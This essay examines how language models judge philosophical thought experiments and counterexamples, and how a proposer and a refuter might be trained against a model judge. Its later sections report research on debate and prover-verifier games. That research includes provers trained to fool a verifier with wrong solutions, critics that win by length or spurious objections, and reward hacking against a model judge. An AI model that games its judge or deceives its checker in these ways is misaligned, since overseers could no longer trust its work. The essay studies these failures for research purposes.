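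Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It also puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it has predicted that you will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the opaque box empty. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Since the money is already in place, taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box would, but people who take only the opaque box usually end up with much more money than people who take both.

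Models don't reproduce this disagreement. In June 2025, the blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that all the models tested would take only the opaque box. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports the same preference in models from early 2026. It also cites 2024 research by Caspar Oesterheld and others, in which models that were better at decision theory were more likely to take one box.

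That correlation doesn't show that taking one box is right, since better models may also be better at picking up a view common in their training text. Oesterheld has since written most of DTBench, a set of 537 questions about such problems. According to Epoch AI, 407 have objectively correct answers, while the other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. A developer can use the first group to check whether a model understands a case, and report its attitudes separately.

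### When the model has read the literature

Gettier's cases have been in print since 1963, and nearly every discussion of them repeats the verdict that Smith doesn't know. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes language models as mainly retrospective, because their answers reflect the views in their training text. A model may therefore give the right verdict on Smith by recalling the literature. If so, its success is weak evidence of how it will judge a new case.

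Researchers can make this problem worse by reusing the same wording to keep a comparison fair. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas in exactly the words that earlier human participants had read. Differences in wording therefore can't explain a disagreement, but if the dilemmas were already published, the models may have seen them before.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested for this by changing a few words in 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used. Their sample of 374 people rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The average ratings for four of the scenarios show the problem:

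| What the person does | People, original wording | People, altered wording | GPT-4o-mini, original wording | GPT-4o-mini, altered wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigns to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Closes the lift door on an elderly neighbour / an elderly mosquito | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
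| Sets traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini mostly responded as if nothing had changed, even though the instructions said that surprising words were not errors. Across all 30 scenarios, the changes in wording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Three other models did somewhat better, including Centaur, which its developers had trained on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 with the original wording, but at 0.46 to 0.64 with the altered wording.

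This is strong evidence that high agreement on published cases can come from familiar wording. It is weaker evidence about current models, since all four were small or old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may distinguish a mosquito from a neighbour. But the method works for any model, and a high score on the original scenarios alone would not have revealed the problem.

Researchers can also write new cases. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) is an early example that generates moral dilemmas for both people and models. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) took twelve scenarios from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words that might give the answer away, and compared models with 22 lay people and 12 professional philosophers. Each philosopher answered three scenarios, and the researchers kept only the best answer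 to each scenario. This sets a high standard for reasoning, but it can't show how philosophers' verdicts are distributed.

A new case may still closely resemble a famous one, so it helps to change the structure of a case as well as its details. The 2025 post on Newcomb's problem tried this informally with a dilemma in which you and an exact copy of you must each decide whether to cooperate. In both problems, your choice is good evidence of what someone else has done, but the models were less inclined to cooperate than to take one box.

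A tester could also change the numbers so that the predictor is right 90% of the time and the transparent box contains $900,000. People who take one box would then receive $900,000 on average, and people who take both would receive $1,000,000. The usual reason for taking one box, that it leaves people richer on average, would now be a reason for taking both. A model that still gives this reason for taking one box is repeating an answer that doesn't fit the new numbers.

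The ten coins case allows a similar test. If we add that Smith knows the company customarily slips ten coins into the chosen applicant's pocket, a model that repeats the standard verdict will get the case wrong.

### What agreement would license

A model that passed all these tests and reliably gave the verdicts people give would be an easy way to find out what people would say. It would not be a second source of evidence about knowledge, because its verdicts would match people's whether people were right or wrong. Using such a model to confirm a panel's verdict would be much like Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

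In terms of probability, let V be people's verdict that Smith doesn't know and M the model's matching verdict. If the model only tracks what people say, then

P(M | V, Smith knows) = P(M | V, Smith doesn't know),

so once we have V, learning M should not change our confidence at all. If we use the model instead of people, we also add its errors to theirs. Suppose the majority of a panel is right about 95% of cases, and the model matches the majority 90% of the time, whether or not the majority is right. The model is then right about 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, or 86%, of cases.

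Using several models doesn't remove this limit, because they tend to favour the same verdicts. Huang found that the models broadly agreed about which dilemmas most favoured breaking a rule. Their training text overlaps, so they are likely to share mistakes.

Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to validate a model against people's answers in every new application. For counterexamples, this means checking the model on the cases that critics propose, which are often unlike anything in print. If a model judges 1,000 proposed counterexamples, people could judge a random 100 of them. If they agree with the model on 90, the rate of agreement across all 1,000 is probably between about 84% and 96%.

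*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* considers a more ambitious use of models, which is to give better verdicts than people do. People often misunderstand thought experiments and respond to irrelevant details, and models might one day avoid both mistakes. In the paper's experiment on free will, models understood the scenario of a fully determined universe better than human participants. But they were still highly sensitive to framing and question order, and the paper concludes that they are not yet a reliable source of philosophical intuitions.

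If a model's verdicts were better than people's, they would sometimes differ from people's, and we would need a reason to accept them. Sometimes we could point to one, such as a sentence in the story that most participants had missed. But people who understand perfectly well what a determined universe is still disagree about whether anyone in it is free. To decide whether to accept a model's verdict on that question, we would have to look at its argument, which we can assess without assuming that the model is a good judge.

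## An experiment in which language models attack and repair definitions

Conceptual analysis involves more than judging cases. In an experiment published in May 2026, Drucker and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave language models the other tasks too. One copy of a model attacked a definition with a counterexample, another copy repaired the definition, and they repeated these two steps. A model then judged whether the counterexamples were any good.

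The experiment covered 20 concepts, ten nouns such as "friend" and "game" and ten verbs such as "to lie" and "to forgive". Drucker wrote a simple starting definition for each. A friend, for example, was a person you like who also likes you. The attacker had to describe a concrete, realistic case that the current definition misclassified. The repairer then had to revise the definition without switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial, or merely listing exceptions.

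In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the attacks and the repairs. It completed six chains of ten rounds for each concept, or 1,200 rounds in all. In the other version, each step went at random to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. These chains ran for 50 rounds each, or 6,000 in all. In half the chains of each version, the models could see all the earlier attacks and repairs, while in the rest they saw only the current definition.

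The judge put each counterexample into one of four classes:

- valid, because the definition is too broad;
- valid, because the definition is too narrow;
- invalid, because the definition already classifies the case correctly;
- invalid, because the case is confusing, unrealistic or beside the point.

Opus 4.5 judged all 1,200 counterexamples from its own chains and 1,800 from the mixed chains. To check the model's judgments, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from rounds 1, 3 and 5 of the Opus chains. They saw the counterexamples in shuffled order and didn't know which round each came from.

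### A lenient judge

One chain began with the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." The attacker described a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. He is still playing a game, so the definition is too narrow. All five people and Opus accepted the counterexample.

Another attack on a definition of "game" used children's make-believe with no fixed rules. If that is a game, a definition that requires rules is too narrow. Four of the five people rejected the counterexample because they said it isn't a game. Opus accepted it on the grounds that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all treat make-believe as a game. The claim about game theorists is wrong, since they study strategic choice and don't classify children's play. The appeal to ordinary usage is better, and the fifth person also found it plausible that make-believe counts.

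Disagreements mostly went in this direction. On average, the people accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. Five people rating 60 items makes 300 pairings of a person's verdict with the model's, and the paper's counts determine how these divide:

| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepted | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| Person rejected | 96 | 108 | 204 |
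| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

The person agreed with Opus in 84 of the 180 pairings (47%) where it accepted a counterexample, and in 108 of the 120 (90%) where it rejected one. So one of these people would probably agree with a rejection by Opus, but would be about as likely to disagree as to agree with an acceptance. Opus accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that people accepted and 47% of those they rejected.

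The people also differed among themselves. The published agreement figures imply that they accepted 12, 13, 23, 23 and 25 of the 60 counterexamples. Opus accepted 36, including all 17 that a majority of the people accepted. Someone who used Opus to filter these counterexamples would therefore lose none that the majority accepted, but 19 of the 36 that remained would be ones that the majority rejected.

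To measure agreement, Drucker and Mahowald used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two judges will sometimes agree by luck. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Opus and the majority agreed on 41 of the 60 items, or 68.3%. Two judges who accepted items at random, one 60% of the time and the other 28%, would agree on about 45.7%. So

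κ = (0.683 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.42.

Kappa between pairs of people ranged from .10 to .38, with an average of .27. Between Opus and individual people, it ranged from .23 to .46, with an average of .33. Opus therefore agreed with individuals about as well as they agreed with one another. Its agreement with the majority vote doesn't show that it was a better judge than the people, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, which makes it easier to agree with.

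The judges also scored how important each counterexample was, from 1 for a trivial edge case to 5 for a fundamental flaw. Opus's scores correlated at .59 with the people's combined scores. This suggests that Opus can often tell better counterexamples from worse ones but accepts too many. A developer might get closer to the people's verdicts by accepting only the counterexamples that Opus also scores as important, although nobody has tested this on these data.

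Model judges are also lenient on other tasks. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well they assess feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high school students. The judges recognised over 96% of the valid outputs but under 25% of the invalid ones. Opus did better on counterexamples, rejecting 53% of those that people rejected.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains a philosophical example of how such a mistake can happen. The dataset has human ratings of 951 critiques of short texts, many of them philosophical. One text tries to derive an "ought" from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three human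 raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model than the one in the counterexample study, gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. The critique sounds like a familiar, respectable objection, which may be why the model didn't check whether it applied.

### Why the people disagreed

Some disagreements were about what a definition meant. In one chain, the definition of accusing was saying that someone did something wrong, and the attacker described a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted this as a counterexample, and a fourth thought the definition handled the case. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean either mentioning an act that is in fact wrong or saying that the act was wrong. On the second reading, the mother seems to accuse the child without meeting the definition, because she never says that leaving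 the milk out was wrong. Nobody had clarified the wording, so the raters may have been testing different definitions.

Discussion can remove much of this disagreement. In the study by Cooper and colleagues, four raters scored 52 critiques separately, with two others scoring some of them, and then spent seven or eight hours in meetings about their scores. They weren't supposed to change a score merely because others disagreed. By the end, only three large disagreements remained. Different readings of the texts were among the most common causes of the original disagreements. Drucker and Mahowald report no such discussion, so their low kappas may understate how much trained people can agree about counterexamples.

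Disagreement among people also makes a model judge harder to check. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' ratings of answers to open-ended questions match people's ratings less closely when people disagree with each other. In those cases, it is often unclear whether the model's rating is a mistake or matches a minority view.

### Longer definitions and fewer valid attacks

The attacks became much less successful as the chains went on. When Opus played both sides, it judged 69% of the first attacks valid, 42–50% of the next two, and only 17–30% from the sixth attack onwards. In the mixed chains, the share of valid attacks fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end.

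The definitions in the mixed chains grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus also scored them from 1 to 5 for accuracy and conciseness. Conciseness fell steadily from 4.9 to 1.7. Accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds and then stopped rising, even though later rounds added many words. Seeing the full history of a chain didn't help the models find valid counterexamples.

Although the repairer had instructions not to merely list exceptions, its definitions read more like lists of special cases as they grew longer. Suppose a model repaired the definition of a game by writing "an activity done for fun, or done professionally by people who need not enjoy it". This covers the poker player but not a bored child whose parents make her play cards, and it wrongly counts accountancy as a game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game, roughly, as voluntarily taking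 on unnecessary obstacles. His definition covers the poker player, who could win more easily by looking at everyone's cards but accepts a rule against it, and it proposes something that games have in common. Wittgenstein had argued that games share no defining feature, only overlapping similarities. If he was right, a list may be the best anyone can do for this concept, but that wouldn't explain why lists appeared for other concepts.

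One possible cause is that models treat length as a sign of quality, a known bias in model judges. Philosophers also make list-like repairs, a habit Williamson calls overfitting.

The mixed chains had a lower share of valid attacks overall, 21% compared with 36% for Opus alone. The 21% figure is a little doubtful, because the paper also gives 16.7% for mixed chains with history and 18.0% for those without, and these can't average 21%. The mixed chains do seem to have included a weak model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Cooper and colleagues measured how often models ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to clear-cut comparisons. GPT-5 had the lowest error of any model, at 0.080, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0.103, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.143, not much better than the 0.173 for random guessing. Ranking critiques isn't the same task as inventing counterexamples, but a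 model that can't tell good critiques from bad ones will probably write some bad ones, and the other models in a mixed chain then have to work with the results.

### Better definitions or a weaker search

Valid attacks may have fallen because the definitions improved and had fewer flaws left to find, or because the attackers became less able to find the flaws that remained.

In the chains without history, the attacker started afresh every round, and only the definition changed. If the search became weaker, it was because a long definition with many clauses is harder to attack than a short one, even when it is no more accurate. To attack "an activity done for fun", you only need to think of a game that isn't fun, but to attack a 95-word definition you have to find a case that gets past every clause, and such a case can be easy to overlook.

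The first two rounds probably improved the definitions. The starting definitions had obvious flaws, as the poker player example shows, and the accuracy scores rose. After that, valid attacks became rarer, but better definitions are a less convincing explanation because accuracy stayed level for nearly fifty rounds. The accuracy scores are only weak evidence, though, because they came from a model and a five-point scale could easily miss an improvement from misclassifying one case in twenty to one in fifty.

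The content of the definitions gives another reason for doubt. Drucker and Mahowald used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to track which conditions appeared in each definition in the Opus chains. "Expert" was one of the hardest concepts to attack, with only 23% of attacks valid, but the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just have knowledge, came and went about four times per chain. Nearly every chain for "to forgive" kept the condition that the forgiver gives up resentment, even though the concept was one of the easiest to attack, with 52% of attacks valid. Two concepts can't establish a pattern, but they show that a definition can be hard to attack while its conditions keep changing.

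The procedure may also have damaged sound definitions. The instructions required a counterexample in every round, so an attacker facing a correct definition could only offer an invalid one, and the repairer then revised the definition anyway. If about a fifth of the attacks in a mixed chain were valid, around forty of its fifty repairs dealt with problems that didn't exist. That would explain how the definitions grew so much without becoming more accurate. A judge that screened each attack before the repair might have prevented many of these changes, but the judging had no effect on the chains.

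The judge's leniency makes the later figures hard to interpret. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a model judge's acceptance rate for its known errors. If the judge accepts a share *p* of all items, including a share *a* of the good ones and a share *b* of the bad ones, the true share of good items is

(p − b) / (a − b).

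For the 60 items that people rated, *a* is 0.875 and *b* is about 0.47. The judge's 60% necessarily corrects to 32%, because both error rates come from the same items. But an acceptance rate of 30%, at the top of the range for the later Opus rounds, corrects to about −42%, which is impossible. A judge that accepted 47% of bad counterexamples would accept at least 47% of any batch, so Opus must have been stricter about the later attacks, perhaps because a longer definition is more likely to contain a clause that seems to handle the case. Drucker and Mahowald suggest reading the model's figures as upper bounds on what people would accept. That is reasonable for the early rounds, but nobody knows how many valid attacks Opus wrongly rejected in the later ones.

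### What the experiment leaves untested

People rated only 60 counterexamples, all from the first five rounds of the Opus chains. Two of the five raters had designed the study. In the Opus chains, the same model wrote the attacks, judged them and repaired the definitions, so a mistake about a concept could affect all three tasks.

Drucker and Mahowald acknowledge that no people played the game under the same rules. Philosophers produce better definitions over long periods, but they can dismiss a bad counterexample, leave a problem alone for a year or start again with a new idea. A philosopher who had to repair a definition after each of fifty consecutive attacks might also end up with a list.

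The experiment did not update the models' parameters, so it doesn't show what they could learn if the same loop were used for training. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. No one seems to have published a replication or repeated the experiment with newer models, which might well do better. In the rankings by Cooper and colleagues, newer and larger models generally judged critiques more accurately, though letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference.

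A researcher could test the two explanations of the falling success rate by planting flaws in long definitions. She could take definitions from late in their chains, delete from each the clause that excludes a well-known counterexample, and ask the same attacker to find a case that each definition gets wrong. If the attacker usually found the planted flaws, its low success rate on the original definitions would be some evidence that they had few flaws of that kind. If it usually missed them, we could infer little about the definitions from the low rate.

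## Training a proposer and a refuter against each other

To turn Drucker and Mahowald's counterexample game into training, a developer would need a reward for each move and an algorithm that updates the models. One player, the proposer, writes and repairs definitions. The other, the refuter, attacks them. A round would go like this:

1. The developer picks a concept.
2. The proposer defines it.
3. The refuter describes a case that the definition supposedly misclassifies, or passes.
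4. The judge accepts or rejects the case.
5. If the judge accepts it, the proposer repairs the definition and the refuter attacks the new version.
6. After a set number of attacks, the algorithm works out the rewards and updates both players.

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains models on philosophical counterexamples. The best evidence about how to design one comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers have trained models in similar games.

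### A round about lying

Suppose the proposer is defining lying and starts with a definition from Drucker and Mahowald's paper: to lie is to say something you don't believe is true. The refuter responds with an actor who announces on stage that he has murdered the king. The judge decides that the actor isn't lying and accepts the counterexample.

One answer from a model judge may be a fluke. In a similar game about mathematics, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) asked the judge eight times and used each side's share of the votes as its reward. If seven of the eight votes favour the refuter, it gets 0.875 and the proposer gets 0.125.

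The algorithm also needs something to compare this score with, so the refuter writes several attacks on the same definition. One might be about a quiz contestant who guesses an answer. This attack gets four votes because the judge can't tell whether "don't believe" covers him. Another might be about a woman who tells a friend that a shop is open, not knowing that it closed last week. She believes what she says, so the definition already gives the right answer about her, and the attack gets one vote. The average reward is 0.5, so the algorithm makes attacks like the one about the actor more likely and attacks like the one about the shop less likely.

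The proposer then writes several repairs. It might define lying as saying something you don't believe in order to make someone else believe it. Or it might define lying as *asserting* something you don't believe, since an actor speaking his lines asserts nothing. Both definitions exclude the actor, and both include the boy with chocolate on his face who fails to fool his mother. A new case can separate them. A defendant denies a theft that the whole courtroom has just watched on film, and he knows nobody will believe him. He seems to be lying, but he isn't trying to make anyone believe him, so only the definition about asserting includes him.

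The proposer's reward should depend on whether its repaired definition survives new attacks, not on whether it deals with the last one. Otherwise the repair "saying something you don't believe, unless you are an actor" would earn as much as either of the better repairs.

### What the judge's errors pay

The judge in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that people accepted and 47% of those that people rejected. If people's verdicts are correct and a refuter gets a reward of 1 when this judge accepts its counterexample and 0 when the judge rejects it or the refuter passes, the average reward is 0.88 for a good counterexample and 0.47 for a bad one. These rewards favor good counterexamples over bad ones, so they give the refuter some push to improve. But they also favor bad counterexamples over passing, so the refuter learns to attack every definition,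 including correct ones.

Subtracting 1 for each rejection changes the average for a good counterexample to 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. A bad one now pays 0.47 − 0.53 = −0.06, slightly less than passing. This sounds like enough to discourage bad attacks, but a refuter is rarely certain that its attack is bad. If the chance that a case is good is *q*, attacking pays

0.75q − 0.06(1 − q),

which is positive whenever *q* is above about 7%. Larger penalties make the refuter more careful:

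| Penalty for a rejection | Average for a good case | Average for a bad case | Attacking beats passing if the chance of a good case is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.06 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.63 | −0.59 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.50 | −1.12 | 69% |

With a penalty of about 2, the refuter therefore learns to attack only when its counterexample is more likely than not to be good. With a penalty of 7, even a counterexample that was certain to be good would earn no reward on average, because the judge wrongly rejects one in eight good ones, and the refuter would learn to pass every time.

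The penalty matters only if the refuter can decline to attack. If it has to attack in every round, as in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, a penalty of 1 turns each reward *r* into 2*r* − 1. The attacks keep the same ranking by reward, and an algorithm that compares each attack's reward with the average will favour the same attacks as before.

A weak refuter gives the proposer little reason to write better definitions. Suppose the refuter must attack, and the proposer gets 1 minus the refuter's reward, with no penalties. A flawless definition can face only bad attacks, so it earns 0.53 on average. A flawed one earns 0.125 when the refuter finds a flaw and 0.53 when it doesn't. If the refuter finds a flaw 30% of the time, the flawed definition earns 0.41 on average, only 0.12 less than the flawless one. If it finds a flaw 90% of the time, the difference is 0.36.

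*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a general condition for games like this to lead to the truth: changes that raise the judge's score must also tend to raise accuracy. The figures of 88% and 47% meet that condition at the start of training. But the 47% is an average over attacks by a model that had never trained against this judge, and a refuter that learns which bad cases the judge accepts could raise it.

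### Choosing the players and the judge

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a single model to play both roles, with different instructions for each. Two separate models would have needed twice the memory. Training a model to attack definitions might also help it write better ones. But the two roles can interfere with each other. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to improve the model's solutions. In philosophy, the two roles would also share the model's mistakes. For example, a model that wrongly treats every game as having fixed rules will write that into its definitions and never attack it. Two models from different developers would probably share fewer such mistakes, but still some.

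Researchers disagree about whether the refuter needs training at all. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. They also cite work by Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by picking the best of many attempts and found that adding a critic helped but improving it added little. Given the payoffs above, training the refuter makes more sense if it is weak at the start, as the models in Drucker and Mahowald's longer chains seem to have been.

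People would be better judges, but they are too slow. Suppose training takes 1,000 updates with 500 attacks in each. At two minutes per attack, judging them all would take almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A more realistic plan is to use a model as the judge and have people check a random sample of its verdicts throughout training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding in its title, which is another reason to keep people involved.

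A model judge can be weaker than the players, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps only if the judge is above some minimum level of ability. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting them. If the same model is both refuter and judge, as Opus was, the first condition isn't met.

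The developer could also let the proposer reply before the judge rules. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, a reply from the solver made its verdicts more accurate. In early tests with the normal judge, a reply made no difference. In philosophy, the proposer could reply that the definition already handles the case. It shouldn't be able to use the reply to change the definition's meaning, because that is a repair.

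### History, length and importance

Showing the refuter all the earlier attacks uses more compute each round and may not help. Opus's attacks were valid 35.0% of the time when it could see the history and 36.0% when it couldn't. The models tested had not been trained to use the history, so training might change the result, but a developer has little reason to start by including the history.

The proposer has more use for the history. Opus's definitions of an expert kept gaining and losing the same condition. A proposer that can't see why a clause is there may delete it and bring back an old mistake. Programmers handle this problem by keeping a test for every bug they have fixed and rerunning all the tests after each change. A developer could likewise keep every accepted counterexample and have the judge test each new definition against all of them. That would catch returning mistakes even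 if the proposer saw only the current definition. It would also preserve the judge's errors, so people should check the stored cases first.

Without a length penalty, definitions are likely to grow, as they did in the mixed chains. Kenton and colleagues set limits of 50 to 150 words on critiques and subtracted more the further a critique went over. For definitions, a developer might subtract 0.005 from the proposer's reward for each word. Ten extra words would then lower that reward by 0.05, so they would help the proposer only if they reduced the refuter's average reward by more than that. If the penalty is too high, the proposer will learn to leave out conditions that the concept needs. Nobody knows the right penalty in advance, and it may differ between concepts, since lying may take more words to define than being a neighbour.

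The developer could also give the refuter a larger reward for exposing serious flaws. Drucker and Mahowald's judges scored importance from 1 to 5, so the developer could multiply the reward for an accepted case by a fifth of its score. The refuter would then receive 1 for a fundamental flaw and 0.2 for a trivial edge case. This would steer it away from oddities that the proposer can only answer by adding an exception. The scores are a rough guide, though, since correlations between pairs of the five human raters ranged from only .23 to .52. The developer should use them to set the size of the reward and not to decide whether a case is valid, because even a trivial counterexample shows that a definition is false.

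### Self-play with an exact check

Self-play means training a model in a game against itself or against another model that is also learning. It works most reliably where a program can check the result.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct. "Helpful" provers learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and "sneaky" provers learned to write incorrect ones that fooled it. The verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at checking solutions from the helpful provers but worse at checking those from the sneaky provers.

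If this design were applied to philosophy, the judge would also learn, from a mixture of genuine and fake counterexamples. But the verifier in the original design could learn only because the researchers knew which solutions were correct. In philosophy, a developer would need people to label the counterexamples, and people disagreed about many of the 60 that Drucker and Mahowald showed them.

Training a model to write checkable solutions can also make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the solver alone and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. A similar model could fill the gaps in a refuter's counterexample without changing its point.

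In a system by Dong and Ma (2025), a conjecturer invents theorems for a prover to prove in a formal language, so a program can check the proofs. The two cooperate, since the conjecturer's job is to give the prover useful practice. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that the conjecturer tends to drift towards artificially complicated theorems of little importance, even though the proofs are checked exactly. Similarly, an accurate judge wouldn't by itself keep a refuter's counterexamples interesting. Chen and Li's remedy is to have the conjecturer aim for a diverse set of theorems. A developer could similarly reward the refuter less for a case that resembles its earlier ones.

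*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a related loop that rediscovered a research-level theorem. The proof checker Lean verified each proof, and the model learned only from earlier proofs in its prompt, with no change to its parameters.

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one model both to invent programming tasks and to solve them. Running the code shows whether a solution is right. The model gets no reward for inventing a task that it always or never solves, and the most reward for one that it solves only occasionally. R-Zero, also from 2025, does not use an exact check. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so any mistake the solver usually makes counts as correct.

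Absolute Zero's rule suggests avoiding concepts on which nearly every attack fails, because they give the algorithm few successes to learn from. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, the share of valid attacks ranged from 12% for "mistake" to 55% for "neighbour", so "neighbour" would be better practice for the refuter. Famous concepts such as lying, consent and knowledge are also a poor choice, because models have probably read a great deal about them and may define them from memory.

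### Debate, where a judge sets the reward

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models through a game in which two of them argue and a judge picks the winner. They hoped pointing out a flaw would be easier than hiding one, so that a judge could reward the better answer even if the judge couldn't have found it alone.

Early attempts to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain, on reading comprehension questions where the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. This setting favours debate because the debaters can tell the judge what the passage says. But the judge of a counterexample can already see the whole story and lacks only a reliable verdict on it.

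Kenton and colleagues came closer to the situation in philosophy, because their judge had no answer key and saw everything except the models' private reasoning. The model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, then switched roles and criticised them. A weaker model judged whether each final answer was correct. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

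When they trained the model to please the judge without a critic, its accuracy rose and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy rose higher and stayed there. The best results on new problems were 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the true answers set the reward. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of what the researchers lost by using a judge instead of the answers. Two percentage points is a small gain, but the steadiness matters more for philosophy. A mathematician can stop training when accuracy starts to fall. Someone training a model on definitions would have no accurate score to watch, so a method that declines after its peak would be nearly useless.

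The critic learned less than one would hope. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers also rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether or not the solution was correct, but it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions became more accurate, but the critic won more and more often with spurious objections.

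In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a determined defence attorney who argues one side whatever the truth. They don't mind if the critic lies, because they discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. This makes sense if the aim is a model that solves problems. In philosophy, though, the refuter may be more useful than the proposer, because people can check a counterexample more easily than a definition. A method that trained the refuter to be dishonest would then lose the more useful model, even if it produced decent definitions.

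### DebateGPT

*Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, describes the closest thing in philosophy to this kind of training. The researchers trained a language model, DebateGPT, to argue with itself. The model wrote the statements of every party in a debate, and an algorithm called ArgRank scored the parties. The researchers then updated the model to favour what had earned high scores.

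ArgRank uses a second language model to estimate, for each pair of statements, how strongly one supports or contradicts the other. It then applies PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. A statement scores well if other well-supported statements support it, and a party's score is the average of its statements' scores. The method has no exact check. It measures how well statements support one another rather than whether they are true, so a party whose false statements all support one another could easily win.

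After training, DebateGPT beat its original version in 59% of 64 debates. If the two were equally good, DebateGPT would do at least this well about 8% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of any improvement. ArgRank was also a poor judge. When Bricman and colleagues compared it with the majority verdict of three team members on 35 debates, it agreed with them 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A method in which people translated the arguments into a formal language by hand agreed with them 80% of the time. Even a clear win by ArgRank's count would therefore have been little evidence that DebateGPT had learned to argue well.

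One cause may be the model that estimates support. The team tested whether several sizes of this model could tell valid arguments from fallacies, and the largest did no better than chance. It seemed to respond to how plausible a conclusion sounded rather than whether it followed from the premises. These models are old, and a current one would probably do much better. DebateGPT is therefore better evidence of how a bad judge affects training than of what self-play could now achieve in philosophy.

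### Would skill at checkable problems carry over?

If exact checks make training reliable, a developer might train a refuter on mathematics or code and hope it also improves at philosophy. Some skills carry over between checkable subjects. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports gains of 16.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.6% on CommonsenseQA, although the training hadn't used either. In *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a model trained both to solve problems and to debate them also became more accurate when working alone. But GPQA and CommonsenseQA have known answers, and nobody seems to have measured whether such training improves philosophical counterexamples. Kenton and colleagues call the move to subjects without checkable answers the most critical open question about their method.

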